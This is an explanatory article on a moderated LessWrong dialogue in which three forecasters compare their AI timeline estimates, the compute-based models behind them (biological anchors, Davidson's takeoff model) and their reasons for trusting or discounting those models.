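# Moderated written dialogues between AI timeline forecasters

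## Who are the forecasters, and what kind of forecast are they arguing about?

Moderated written dialogues on AI timelines are typed conversations in which forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will advance question one another, guided by a moderator, and then publish the text. The best-known example, *AI Timelines*, appeared in November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum for essays about reasoning and AI. The forecasters were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had each already spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum, moderated. The three forecasters gave central estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do almost all remote work.

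### Timelines, medians and the wording of the question

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is usually a probability distribution, in which the forecaster divides 100% among the coming years, the far future and "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and it does not show how wide the spread is. Erdil's median was 40 years out, but he gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175. When Kokotajlo pressed him on why the remaining engineering should last into the 2060s, Erdil replied that he had no particular reason to expect that length; the figure expressed the betting odds he would accept.

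Forecasters' distributions can also overlap when their medians are far apart. Cotra put about a 25% chance on the world moving at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's median scenario, and about 15% on it moving at least as slowly as in Erdil's, so she considered both scenarios plausible. Habryka warned that the curves the three had drawn were rough, especially at the two ends.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, loosely means AI that matches people in every area, which could describe several events years apart. Erdil expected to see systems that could pass for human in casual conversation but couldn't do an ordinary job. Cotra disliked the term because she thought AI could transform research while still being much worse than people at learning unfamiliar skills. The flexible learner that many people picture would then come later. She preferred "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect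 on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because definitions differ, two forecasters who both predict "AGI by 2040" may expect very different futures, and a disagreement about dates may only be a disagreement about what counts as AGI.

Forecasters deal with this by operationalising the question, which means replacing a loose phrase with a condition that can be checked. The dialogue's main question, taken from a slide deck Cotra had shared, was in what year AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Specifying 2023 keeps the set of jobs fixed as the economy changes. The word "could" makes the question about ability rather than adoption, since employers may be slow to use a system that is good enough. It also leaves room for argument, because nobody can directly observe a replacement that no employer has tried. A second question asked when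 humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023, which is easier to measure but much further from daily experience. Habryka conceded that both questions were imperfect.

### The three participants in November 2023

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI on a team that developed its models' capabilities. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario in which useful AI assistants become widespread around the start of 2026. He had begun studying AI timelines in 2020 by comparing about half a dozen forecasting methods, including surveys of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic output, and inference from stock prices. He concluded that Cotra's method was the best and used it as his starting point, even where he disputed her numbers.

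Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds research on risks from AI. Her reputation as a forecaster came from a long draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). When she released it, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its estimates were still very much in flux, but it became a standard reference. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast of TAI he knew of, and AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) is a long interview with Cotra about its structure. By the time of the dialogue, she considered Kokotajlo one of the few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers, both on how TAI would come about and on how fast the field would move.

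Erdil worked at Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI trends. He had been building newer versions of the model that the other two used, so his long median did not come from unfamiliarity with it. In comments on LessWrong, he had defended comparing computers with brains by the amount of arithmetic they perform, and had objected to comparing them only by the speed of individual signals.

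### The biological anchors model

In the model that all three took as their reference, computation is the main driver of AI progress. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the reasons for relying so heavily on computation: many techniques succeeded only once researchers had enough computing power to run them, larger training runs have brought fairly regular gains, and computation, unlike "better ideas", has a unit of measurement.

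To make her forecast, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then the year in which some project could afford that much.

For the first estimate, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The answer depends on what one counts. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so growing up over a billion seconds (about 32 years) takes some 10²⁴ operations. She found this implausibly low, because it was only about ten times what the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar had already used, and raised it by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At the other extreme, one can count all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which are based on how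 much computation it would take to train an artificial network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as a brain.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
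| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The "horizon" is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Habryka's illustration for readers was balancing a broom, where feedback comes in under a second, against running a company, where it takes months or years. Cotra's formula multiplies three quantities:

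training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

The last of these grows with the number of parameters (P), the adjustable values inside a network. She estimated it at about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸.

Cotra estimated the cost of training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second of experience, and set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Under the parameter rule, training takes about 65 billion horizons, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which would cost $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price. The cost rises in proportion to the horizon, so the same network would cost about $65,000 to train with one-second feedback and about $2 trillion with one-year feedback.

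Cotra took the high-compute end of the range seriously because a transformative model, she argued, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. Standard training methods are much less efficient. OpenAI's Dota-playing system needed the equivalent of 7,000 years of play, while a professional trains for a few. Shorter horizons might be enough if trainers rewarded behaviour that people already know leads to good results later, or built long tasks out of short steps of reasoning. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and noted that much of the disagreement among the people she had consulted came from differing intuitions about it.

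Kokotajlo was among those who leaned towards short horizons. In the dialogue he proposed a mixture of 100 trillion short examples of predicting what comes next and at most 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds. If each short example counts as one second, the long tasks at most double the total, whereas a million-second horizon for all the data would multiply it by a million. By then Cotra also saw large language models (systems trained to predict text) with mostly short-horizon training as the default route, though she expected them to need more computation and engineering than he did.

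Affordability depends on trends that are easier to measure. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would rise to 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra combined these assumptions with the anchors to estimate about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Some of the assumptions have since proved too conservative. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that, in data from 2020 to 2025, computation adjusted for better algorithms grew faster each year than Cotra had assumed.

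### What Davidson's takeoff model adds

In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates until a transformative system arrives. Her colleague Tom Davidson thought this left out something important, because AI that can do only part of human work can still help build its successor. He set out the alternative in a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch wrote the software, and Davidson thanked Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for their feedback.

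The report measures AI inputs in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If methods improve tenfold, one operation counts for ten. Davidson marks two points on that scale, the first where AI could readily do 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, by value, and the second where it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. His best guess was that the second point takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, although he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

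He calls the time between the two points takeoff. In his best-guess case, the full model put takeoff at about 12 years with human effort alone, and about five once the AI systems' own contribution to research was added. The difference comes from a feedback loop. When a system takes over some research tasks, algorithms and chips improve sooner, so the next system is more capable and takes over more. The early speedups are modest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses conservatively that AI able to do 20% of tasks in the wider economy would also do 20% of those in AI research and would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3. If it did 40% of the research tasks, the factor would be about 1.8.

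Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors model gave with the same assumptions about training requirements. The feedback loop accounts for only part of that difference, because he also allowed for larger budgets and for running very many copies of a system at once. His model leaves out delays between developing an AI and deploying it, and it does not treat training data as a separate constraint. Including these factors would make the forecast later if deployment is slow or data is scarce.

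### Cruxes, and why a conversation might find them

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Many points in a debate are not cruxes, whether or not the participants agree on them. For example, Cotra remarked in the dialogue that useful products had appeared more slowly than she had expected. Kokotajlo agreed and admitted that he had made a similar mistake, but he said this would move his forecast by only a few years and could not be the main reason they disagreed.

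Separate essays make such distinctions hard to draw. Each author picks an endpoint and decides which objections to answer, and a reader comparing two long lists of reasons cannot tell which ones each conclusion depends on. Kokotajlo and Erdil had both commented on Davidson's report, yet Kokotajlo began the session by saying that he did not understand Erdil's views well at all. In conversation, one forecaster can describe a piece of evidence and ask whether it would change the other's forecast. A moderator can also check whether he understands a participant's view. Habryka guessed that Cotra expected AI to become good at wholly unfamiliar tasks within a few years, and was surprised when she said she leaned slightly the other way.

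Some disagreements may have no crux. Cotra gave Kokotajlo's fast scenario a 25% chance, and he gave it 50%. She pointed out that this difference amounts to roughly one bit of evidence, about as much as the answer to a single yes-or-no question can supply. A gap that small can come from many slight differences in judgement, none of which would change either person's mind by itself.

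## How was the 2023 dialogue set up and moderated?

The participants wrote the dialogue with a feature that LessWrong had opened to all its users in October 2023, a month before the text appeared. The site already had posts and open comment sections. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, which introduced the feature, a dialogue is a space where a few invited people write to each other. The LessWrong team had run only about ten dialogues by then, but hoped that people would find it easier to explain their views to one particular person than to an unknown audience.

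### LessWrong's dialogue feature

A user starts a dialogue by choosing a title and inviting the other participants, who should already have agreed to take part. Everyone types in a shared editor modelled on Google Docs, where they can see each other's drafts as they are written. Someone who sees where a partner's paragraph is going can start drafting a reply immediately, as long as the partner posts first. The team thought this offered the speed of a conversation in which people interrupt each other, while letting everyone finish.

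Participants can also edit the text before or after they publish it, for instance to cut remarks about having to leave for dinner, so a published dialogue may leave out parts of the conversation. If one participant changes a passage that another wrote, the change appears only as a suggestion, which the original writer can accept or reject.

In *Announcing Dialogues*, Habryka advised users of the feature to open with a summary of a known disagreement when talking to a friend, and with questions when they knew their partner less well. Partners could reply hours or days apart, but his best experiences came when both typed at the same time, because people then responded more directly to each other's doubts. He suggested agreeing in advance that the dialogue could be published, since many people would not think a long private conversation worth their time. He also recommended publishing after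 three or four substantial exchanges and adding more later if readers were interested.

To find a partner, users could list topics in the comments under the announcement or fill in a form that only the LessWrong team would see. The team would introduce two people if the match looked good for both. Habryka posted half a dozen topics of his own, none of them AI timelines, and offered to spend five to ten hours on a dialogue with a suitable partner. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for discussing how to do the most good, introduced dialogues on 21 November 2023, alongside a week of debate about donations.

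### The questions and the starting forecasts

Before the session, Habryka chose two questions, one on remote jobs and one on a thousandfold rise in energy use, so that the forecasters would be arguing about the same events. He warned that most people would put both events later than the date they usually give for their timelines.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed to forecast the same event, which reduced one possible source of confusion. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to forecast a weaker form of AI than she did, because he held views about society that she did not share. She accepted that this mattered less when they both answered the remote-jobs question, but she doubted that the wording could remove its influence completely.

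The forecasters submitted their probability distributions before they started talking, and Habryka and colleagues put graphs of them at the top of the published text. A reader later took the energy medians for Kokotajlo and Erdil from these graphs but gave no figure for Cotra.

| Forecaster | Median wait, remote jobs | Year mentioned in the session | Median year, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | 2031 |
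| Cotra | 13 years | about 2037 | – |
| Erdil | 40 years | about 2065 | 2177 |

The years in the third column don't match the waits exactly because the participants rounded them in conversation.

Erdil gave a one-in-three chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of one longer than 175 years, or past 2198. These figures imply about a 17% chance of a wait between 40 and 75 years and about a 13% chance of one between 75 and 175 years.

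The energy forecasts were much further apart than those for remote jobs. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At a steady growth rate from 2023, Kokotajlo's median would require energy use to double about every ten months, and Erdil's about every 15 years. Another reader compiled historical figures in which the fastest doubling, from 1960 to 1978, took 18 years. Even Erdil's median therefore implies faster growth than any in that series, sustained for about 150 years.

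Kokotajlo, however, expected almost all the growth to come at the end. The reader who had taken the medians from the graphs assumed even growth and calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 32-fold increase in energy use by 2027. Kokotajlo replied that his median for energy use in 2027 was the same as the reader's. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within another year, and a self-replicating economy run by robots within about three years of that.

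In another comment, Kokotajlo said he expected AI to become able to do 99% of remote work and 99% of all work in the same year, perhaps the same month. He thought businesses would take longer to hand the work over.

### How the three hours went

Habryka opened by asking each forecaster to guess which of their beliefs the other two most disagreed with, since those disagreements might explain why their forecasts differed. Each forecaster therefore had to describe the others' views as well as their own, and the others could correct any mistakes.

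Kokotajlo thought that he and Cotra differed because he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain and expected mostly short-horizon training to be enough. Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. Kokotajlo had also believed that Davidson's takeoff model caused the largest change in her forecast. She answered that this change was closely tied to her becoming less confident that long-horizon training was necessary.

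Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, especially the claim that energy use could rise a thousandfold within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this scepticism was a poor guide to the truth but did not know how to settle the disagreement, so he suggested concentrating on remote jobs. Erdil agreed, and they stopped discussing the energy question, on which their medians were 146 years apart.

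Habryka next proposed looking for cruxes between Kokotajlo and Cotra before turning to Erdil. Kokotajlo and Cotra discussed how well language models learn from examples, how reliably they handle unusual inputs, and how much an automated engineer would speed up research. After a long reply from Cotra, Kokotajlo wrote that they seemed to agree qualitatively and disagree quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right. Both expected the same obstacles and kinds of solution, but they disagreed about whether the solutions would take four years or longer.

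When this part of the conversation slowed down, Habryka summarised it and Kokotajlo offered a menu of topics:

- He could describe AGI arriving by a very early date, such as December 2024 or 2026, and the others could pick out the least likely steps.
- Someone with no secrets to protect could sketch what they would try to build by 2030 if they ran a major AI company.
- The group could discuss a published forecast by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt of what language models would be able to do in 2030.
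- Cotra or Erdil could describe how 2035 might pass without AGI even though nothing had slowed AI progress down.

Cotra predicted that she would find an early-AGI story plausible but give it a probability two to five times lower than Kokotajlo's. She thought Steinhardt's forecast was tame compared with what she and Kokotajlo considered possible.

Erdil then described his own median world, which came closest to the last option on the menu. In it, AI becomes a valuable industry within ten years without transforming the economy. Kokotajlo responded with three numbered questions: when AGI would finally arrive, why the systems of 2030 could not do an OpenAI engineer's work, and what would happen if a company deliberately put such a system in charge. Erdil answered all three under the same numbers, whereas two might easily have gone unanswered in a spoken conversation.

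The conversation moved on to transfer, the ability to do well at tasks unlike those a system was trained on. Kokotajlo had also posted a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026, noting that the group could delete it if nobody wanted to discuss it. They discussed it, and each estimated how their probability of AGI by 2027 would change as the stages came true. Habryka ended with a summary, which all three forecasters marked with a thumbs-up.

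### What the moderator did

As moderator, Habryka asked about the assumptions behind the forecasts, suggested possible cruxes, and argued with the participants when he did not follow their reasoning.

Early on, the moderator asked how far the forecasts allowed for governments restricting AI or companies choosing to go slower because of its risks. Models based on computation usually leave this out, so two forecasters could appear to disagree about technology when they disagreed about politics. Kokotajlo admitted he had assumed a delay of at most a year. He had mostly been arguing with people whose forecasts were decades later than his, so he had not thought a few years worth investigating. Cotra treated regulation as one of many ordinary sources of delay, such as companies' worries about bad publicity, that she thought any important technology would face. Erdil was more concerned about obstacles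 he had not thought of than about these.

None of them treated a deliberate slowdown as the reason for the gap, and Habryka moved on. His question also matters for judging the forecasts afterwards. A reader asked whether the participants, if proved wrong, would blame their models or government action. Someone replied with a test based on the largest training run in 2030. If it used about as much computation as the largest run in 2023, governments had probably intervened. If it used several orders of magnitude more, on systems of broadly the same kind, and AGI had still not arrived, the short-timeline model was wrong.

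Habryka was sceptical when Kokotajlo argued that AI able to work as a remote engineer would greatly accelerate research. He asked how much extra engineers would help if computation drives progress. He had the impression that algorithms had changed little in recent years and that most of the gains had come from larger training runs. Erdil corrected him, estimating that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year, and the other two agreed. Habryka explained that he had considered one doubling a year fairly little.

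He then put a similar objection to Cotra. She had listed the engineering work behind each new model, and he asked why doing that work ten times faster should make AGI arrive ten times sooner, when it would not produce chips ten times faster. Cotra agreed that a tenfold speedup was harder to reach than Kokotajlo thought. Kokotajlo clarified that by "10x faster" he had meant progress in algorithms only, rather than AI progress as a whole.

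Erdil said that algorithms were improving considerably more slowly than training computation was growing, whereas Kokotajlo attributed about half of all progress to algorithms. Nobody asked whether they were measuring progress differently, though their claims are hard to reconcile otherwise.

Habryka also suggested that Kokotajlo and Cotra might mainly disagree about whether AGI would arrive before the compute overhang ran out. The overhang is the room to enlarge training runs quickly by spending more on chips that can already be bought. He asked for their probabilities, and Cotra put the chance at about 25% for the next three to four years. Kokotajlo agreed that they disagreed about this, but he thought the disagreement followed from the points they were already discussing, so it was not a separate crux.

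The suggestion was still useful because Habryka saw that it could make the graphs misleading. A forecaster who expects the overhang to be enough will put the date within a few years. One who thinks faster chips or much better algorithms will be needed will put it much later, with little probability in between. A small disagreement about how much computation is necessary can therefore produce a large difference between their medians. This may explain part of the nine-year gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra.

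The participants also checked their understanding by restating positions. One paraphrase of Erdil's view was that more computation and some easier work might be enough to reach AGI, but if they are not, nobody has another concrete route and the date becomes very hard to forecast. Erdil called this basically right, but added that uncertainty alone does not make a forecast later, so he had to choose a typical timescale. He would choose a long one for a possible technology that nobody has a plan to build.

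Habryka's guesses about people's views were useful even when they were wrong. When he guessed wrong about Cotra's view of transfer, she responded by explaining that AI could be excellent at coding but still poor at learning unfamiliar skills. This became one of the main points in the closing summary.

Habryka wrote in the overview at the top of the post that seeing AI become much better at transfer would move all participants substantially towards shorter timelines. But in the closing summary, which the forecasters approved, it would move Erdil and Cotra, while Kokotajlo does not regard extreme transfer as a crux. The summary is the better guide to Kokotajlo's view, since he had a chance to object to it.

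### What the procedure left out

Time was the most obvious constraint. Habryka wrote in the overview that the group hadn't been able to go into as much depth as they wanted, especially on the six-stage scenario. The scenario's early stages were ambiguous, as was a later one in which AI does almost all of a company's research. Erdil had assumed that such a system could also run the rest of the company. When Cotra questioned his estimate, he said that if the system could do only the research, his probability might rise slightly from the previous stage or not at all, and that the exact figure depended on what "AGI" meant.

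Kokotajlo and Cotra also got the first and more sustained part of the moderator's attention. Their medians were 9 years apart, and Cotra's and Erdil's were 27 years apart, but the gaps were almost equal in proportion. Cotra's median was about 3.3 times as far away as Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's was about 3.1 times as far away as hers. The order had a drawback, because Kokotajlo had begun by saying that he hardly understood Erdil's views. The two later had dinner together and found a possible bet, which was more definite than anything three hours of moderated writing had produced between them. It was about when AI assistants could do the programming for Kokotajlo's research ideas. Kokotajlo expected this within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

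Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and confidentiality limited what he could say. He believed that researchers still had many easy improvements to algorithms to find, and he had specific ones in mind but was reluctant to describe them. The other participants had to decide how much to trust his judgement without being able to examine the basis for it.

Nobody asked the forecasters for their medians again at the end, so readers can't tell whether the session changed their views, though each forecaster said what evidence would. The nearest substitute is the probabilities they gave for AGI by 2027 before any stage of the scenario had happened: 50% for Kokotajlo, 20% for Cotra and 6% for Erdil. Kokotajlo's figure fits his opening median, and Cotra's is close to the 25% she had earlier given his scenario. This suggests their views changed little, although "AGI" is less precisely defined than the remote-jobs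 question, and three hours is a short time to revise years of thinking.

### How readers received the format

LessWrong's staff "curated" the post, meaning they selected it to recommend to readers. The curator thought many people's timelines had shortened over the previous few years, partly because of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's work, and valued seeing where their models differed. The curator much less often heard Erdil's objection that something important might be missing and that larger models might not supply it. They also praised the post for putting precise questions and numbers at the start, and appreciated the overview because dialogues can be hard to get through.

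One reader considered most of the discussion wasted effort because it relied too much on broad comparisons and too little on how the first AGI systems would work. Another objected to the title, *AI Timelines*, arguing that there should be more dialogues on the subject and this one had taken the obvious name. In the comments, a third reader said he thought language models lacked long-term memory and the ability to work by exploration and revision. Kokotajlo answered him point by point, and they began looking for predictions to bet on.

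In early 2025, a reviewer wrote under the post that the main considerations still seemed important, but was unsure how much anyone had changed their mind. The reviewer thought the dialogue's greatest effect might have been to let Kokotajlo try the scenario exercise for the first time. Kokotajlo replied that he and others had since run versions of it several times. He said participants had told them that the discussion was less valuable than having to write out their own median scenario, so more recent sessions had focused on the writing.

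## How far should a forecaster trust a model of AI progress?

Erdil's median forecast was 40 years and Cotra's was 13. Yet in the dialogue Habryka moderated, Erdil said he would more or less share her forecast for remote jobs if he fully accepted the kind of model she used. Much of their disagreement therefore came from how far each trusted that kind of model.

### A forecast in two parts

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like Davidson's takeoff model had captured all or most of what mattered. He considered that fairly high for one class of models in such an uncertain field. If the model turned out to be wrong in important ways, he expected a much longer wait, because he found the other route he mentioned, large advances in software, much less compelling.

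A forecast of this kind is a mixture of forecasts, one for each case, each weighted by that case's probability. Erdil's mixture contains a forecast like Cotra's for the case where the model is right and one with long timelines for the case where it is wrong. He did not write out either one, but his other figures limit what they can be.

Suppose the Cotra-like forecast gives an 85% chance of arrival within 40 years. This figure is an assumption, though it fits Cotra's own 15% for a world at least as slow as Erdil's median scenario. For the combined median to be 40 years, the two forecasts together must give 50% by then:

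0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × (chance under the long forecast) = 50%

The long forecast must therefore give a 15% chance of arrival within 40 years. That chance would be 25% if the assumed figure were 75%, and 5% if it were 95%.

In the text by Habryka and colleagues, Erdil gave a one in three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one in five chance that it would exceed 175. These estimates narrow the long forecast further. The Cotra-like forecast has reached between 85% and 100% by year 75, so the long forecast must be between 33% and 48%. By year 175, the same reasoning puts the long forecast between 60% and 75%, so its median must lie between 75 and 175 years. Erdil did not find it plausible that AI would remain out of reach after 300 years of progress in hardware and software. He thought that over that timescale, the growth in computing power alone would make possible many things that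 look infeasible in the next few decades.

Calculating how the median depends on the weight requires choosing specific curves. The table below uses two lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped when plotted on a scale where each doubling of the wait covers the same distance. One has a median of 13 years and 85% of its probability before year 40, and the other has a median of 120 years and 15% of its probability before year 40. Weighted equally, they give a 36% chance of a wait longer than 75 years and an 18% chance of one longer than 175 years, close to Erdil's 33% and 20%.

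| Weight on the model | Combined median wait | Chance of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 years | 36% |
| 60% | 29 years | 30% |
| 70% | 22 years | 24% |
| 80% | 18 years | 18% |
| 100% | 13 years | 5% |

The median falls quickly as the weight on the model rises, because the long forecast contributes little probability in the early decades. With a 50% weight on the model, the Cotra-like forecast has to reach 85% before the total reaches half, but with an 80% weight it has to reach only about 62%, which takes 18 years. Two people who chose these different weights could agree on everything inside the model, and on what to expect if it fails, and still have medians 22 years apart.

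Erdil's short-term figures don't quite fit this account. Cotra gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2027, so giving her forecast half the weight should produce at least 10%, but Erdil gave 6%. The gap is small and "AGI" is a loose term, but he may have expected slower progress than Cotra in the first few years even if the model was right.

### Distrust of extreme conclusions

The 50% reflected Erdil's scepticism about arguments with wild conclusions. He thought one could tell a compelling story for a thousandfold rise in energy use and another against it, and he found it hard to judge how much either should convince him. The same scepticism widened his forecast for remote jobs, though by less.

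Such caution is reasonable because an argument should move someone less if people often produce equally persuasive arguments for false claims. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 2% chance, and expects to meet an argument this good 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The argument then triples the odds, which raises the probability to only about 6%. The forecaster can reasonably still doubt the conclusion without having found a flaw in the argument. But the result depends heavily on the initial 2%, and the forecaster cannot derive that number from a feeling that the conclusion is wild.

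In place of this scepticism, Kokotajlo preferred to rely on models, debates between people with different views, and debates about the models themselves. His reply does not remove Erdil's difficulty, because a model is also an argument that may be wrong. However, others can check a model's assumptions one at a time, as researchers have done with Cotra's figures for the growth of computation.

### The comparison with fractional Kelly betting

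Erdil compared his caution to a gambling rule, fractional Kelly betting, which SimonM (2021), in *Never go full Kelly*, explains. The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. Morse, in notes on his personal website, writes it as

f = p − (1 − p) / b

where f is the fraction of one's money to stake, p is the bettor's own probability of winning, and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. At even odds b is 1, so someone who believes the chance of winning is 60% should stake 20%.

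SimonM considers staking the full Kelly amount too aggressive for most people, partly because the swings in wealth are hard to bear and partly because bettors don't know exactly how good their own estimates are. Even odds imply that the market puts the chance at 50%, and other bettors may know something that this one doesn't. If the bettor gives the two estimates equal weight, the probability falls from 60% to 55% and the stake from 20% to 10%. In general, a bettor who gives their own estimate a weight of one half, or one third, stakes that fraction of the full Kelly amount. The rule of thumb in *Never Go Full Kelly* is that a half suits someone who knows as much as the market but knows different things.

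Erdil argued that a forecaster's model has a good chance of being wrong, so the forecaster should defer somewhat to other opinion. His 50% weight on the model is like the bettor's weight on a private estimate. The comparison is weaker for the other 50%. The bettor moves towards a price that other people have backed with money, but when Habryka suggested that Erdil might be relying on the market's apparent lack of concern about AGI, Erdil said he would not put much weight on that. He thought it was hard to tell what prices would look like if investors did expect AGI soon. His long forecast was therefore largely his own judgement. Deferring to the other two participants would have made it earlier, since the average of the three probabilities for AGI by 2027 is about 25%.

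Another argument for smaller stakes comes from the mathematician Edward Thorp. According to *Why fractional Kelly?*, he recommended them mainly because bettors tend to overestimate their chances and because staking too much does more harm than staking too little. In his example, halving the stake reduces the growth rate by at most a quarter. Thorp's argument would support a later AI forecast only if past forecasts by people who use models of AI progress have usually been too early.

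### The record of compute-based forecasts

Cotra thought the record favoured the models, and that Erdil's 50% was too low for a claim as broad as "enough computation will lead to AGI". She and Kokotajlo were imagining agents built from language models, but the claim also covers a simulation of evolution and many possibilities in between, and one route could succeed even if another failed. Erdil accepted this as a reason to consider a wider range of compute requirements and to give the whole class of models more weight, but not to go much above 50%. He thought they could easily be missing something important, even though any specific omission he could name was unlikely to be the one.

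He gave an example of a consideration he had missed. He had at first treated the evolution anchor, the largest in Cotra's report, as a solid upper limit on what AGI would need. He later realised that it didn't correct for a selection effect. Only beings whose planet produced intelligence can make such an estimate, so Earth may have needed much less evolution than is typical. The correction turned out not to matter when he worked through the details, but he couldn't have known that in advance. He saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

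Cotra also argued that almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would start getting interesting had used computation. She thought the roboticist Hans Moravec was "looking super good". Erdil disagreed. He said he had a second-hand impression that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain's performance around 2010. If that happened in 2037, Cotra's median year, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22, or about 2.2 times as long.

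How well Moravec did depends partly on when AI will match the brain, which Cotra and Erdil were debating. If it does so in 2027, his forecast will have been too short by a factor of about 1.8, and if it takes until 2063, by a factor of about 3.4. Cotra was also judging him on when AI would become interesting, while Erdil was judging him on when it would equal the brain. Cotra's more important claim was that other methods had done worse, but one successful forecaster, picked out decades later, is weak support for it. A fair test would include the compute-based forecasts that failed.

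Cotra gave another reason for confidence. She imagined someone who thought it equally likely that AI would become more and more interesting as computation grew, or that it would stay uninteresting because researchers lacked some deep insight. Recent progress, she argued, should move that person strongly towards the first view. Erdil agreed, but said he would expect more computation to make AI more interesting even if it could never lead to AGI by itself. This is a good answer, because evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. The progress up to 2023 was therefore strong evidence that computation matters, but much weaker evidence that it would be enough.

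### Hofstadter's law and the planning fallacy

Even a forecaster who trusts the model may need to allow for delays. Cotra felt that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joking rule that things take longer than people expect, even when they take the rule into account. Erdil thought Cotra's timetable had the same problem compared with his own.

Kokotajlo suggested that they disagreed about how to make the correction. He would add about three years, whereas the other two seemed to multiply the whole wait by some factor. Erdil confirmed that he would multiply when moving any forecast later, unless he had a strong field-specific reason to add a fixed amount.

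Kokotajlo saw Hofstadter's law as basically the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take. He argued that it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not to those made by extrapolating a trend. Nobody halves the slope of a solar power growth graph to allow for the law. He thought the short-timeline scenarios looked more like imagined steps and the longer ones more like extrapolated trends, so he lengthened only the short ones. He could easily see AGI happening in 2025, about two years away, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. He was willing to add a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

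His own figures can't show which method is better, because doubling a two-year wait is the same as adding two years. The difference becomes clearer with a simple formula:

wait = orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose AGI needs four more orders of magnitude and the world gains one a year, so the wait is four years. If the forecaster has underestimated the requirement by two orders of magnitude, the wait grows to six years. If instead growth is half as fast as expected, the wait doubles to eight. Both mistakes together make it 12 years, which is close to Cotra's median. A forecaster can correct a modest mistake about the requirement by adding a few years, but correcting a mistake about the pace means multiplying the whole wait.

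Kokotajlo was right that a measured trend doesn't suffer from the planning fallacy the way a plan does. But a trend in computation only predicts how much computation people will have. A forecaster must still judge how much is enough and how long the remaining engineering will take, both of which involve imagining steps. Trends can also change, for instance when companies can no longer increase their spending as quickly.

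Kokotajlo admitted that he had probably fallen for the planning fallacy when he earlier assumed that at least one AI company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. By the time of the dialogue, he thought that engineering work and the companies' lack of conviction might well limit progress more than computation would over the next five years. Cotra had a related worry, partly from a post about bets on self-driving cars. She suspected that Kokotajlo sometimes concluded that something was only a few years away because he could see how someone would do it.

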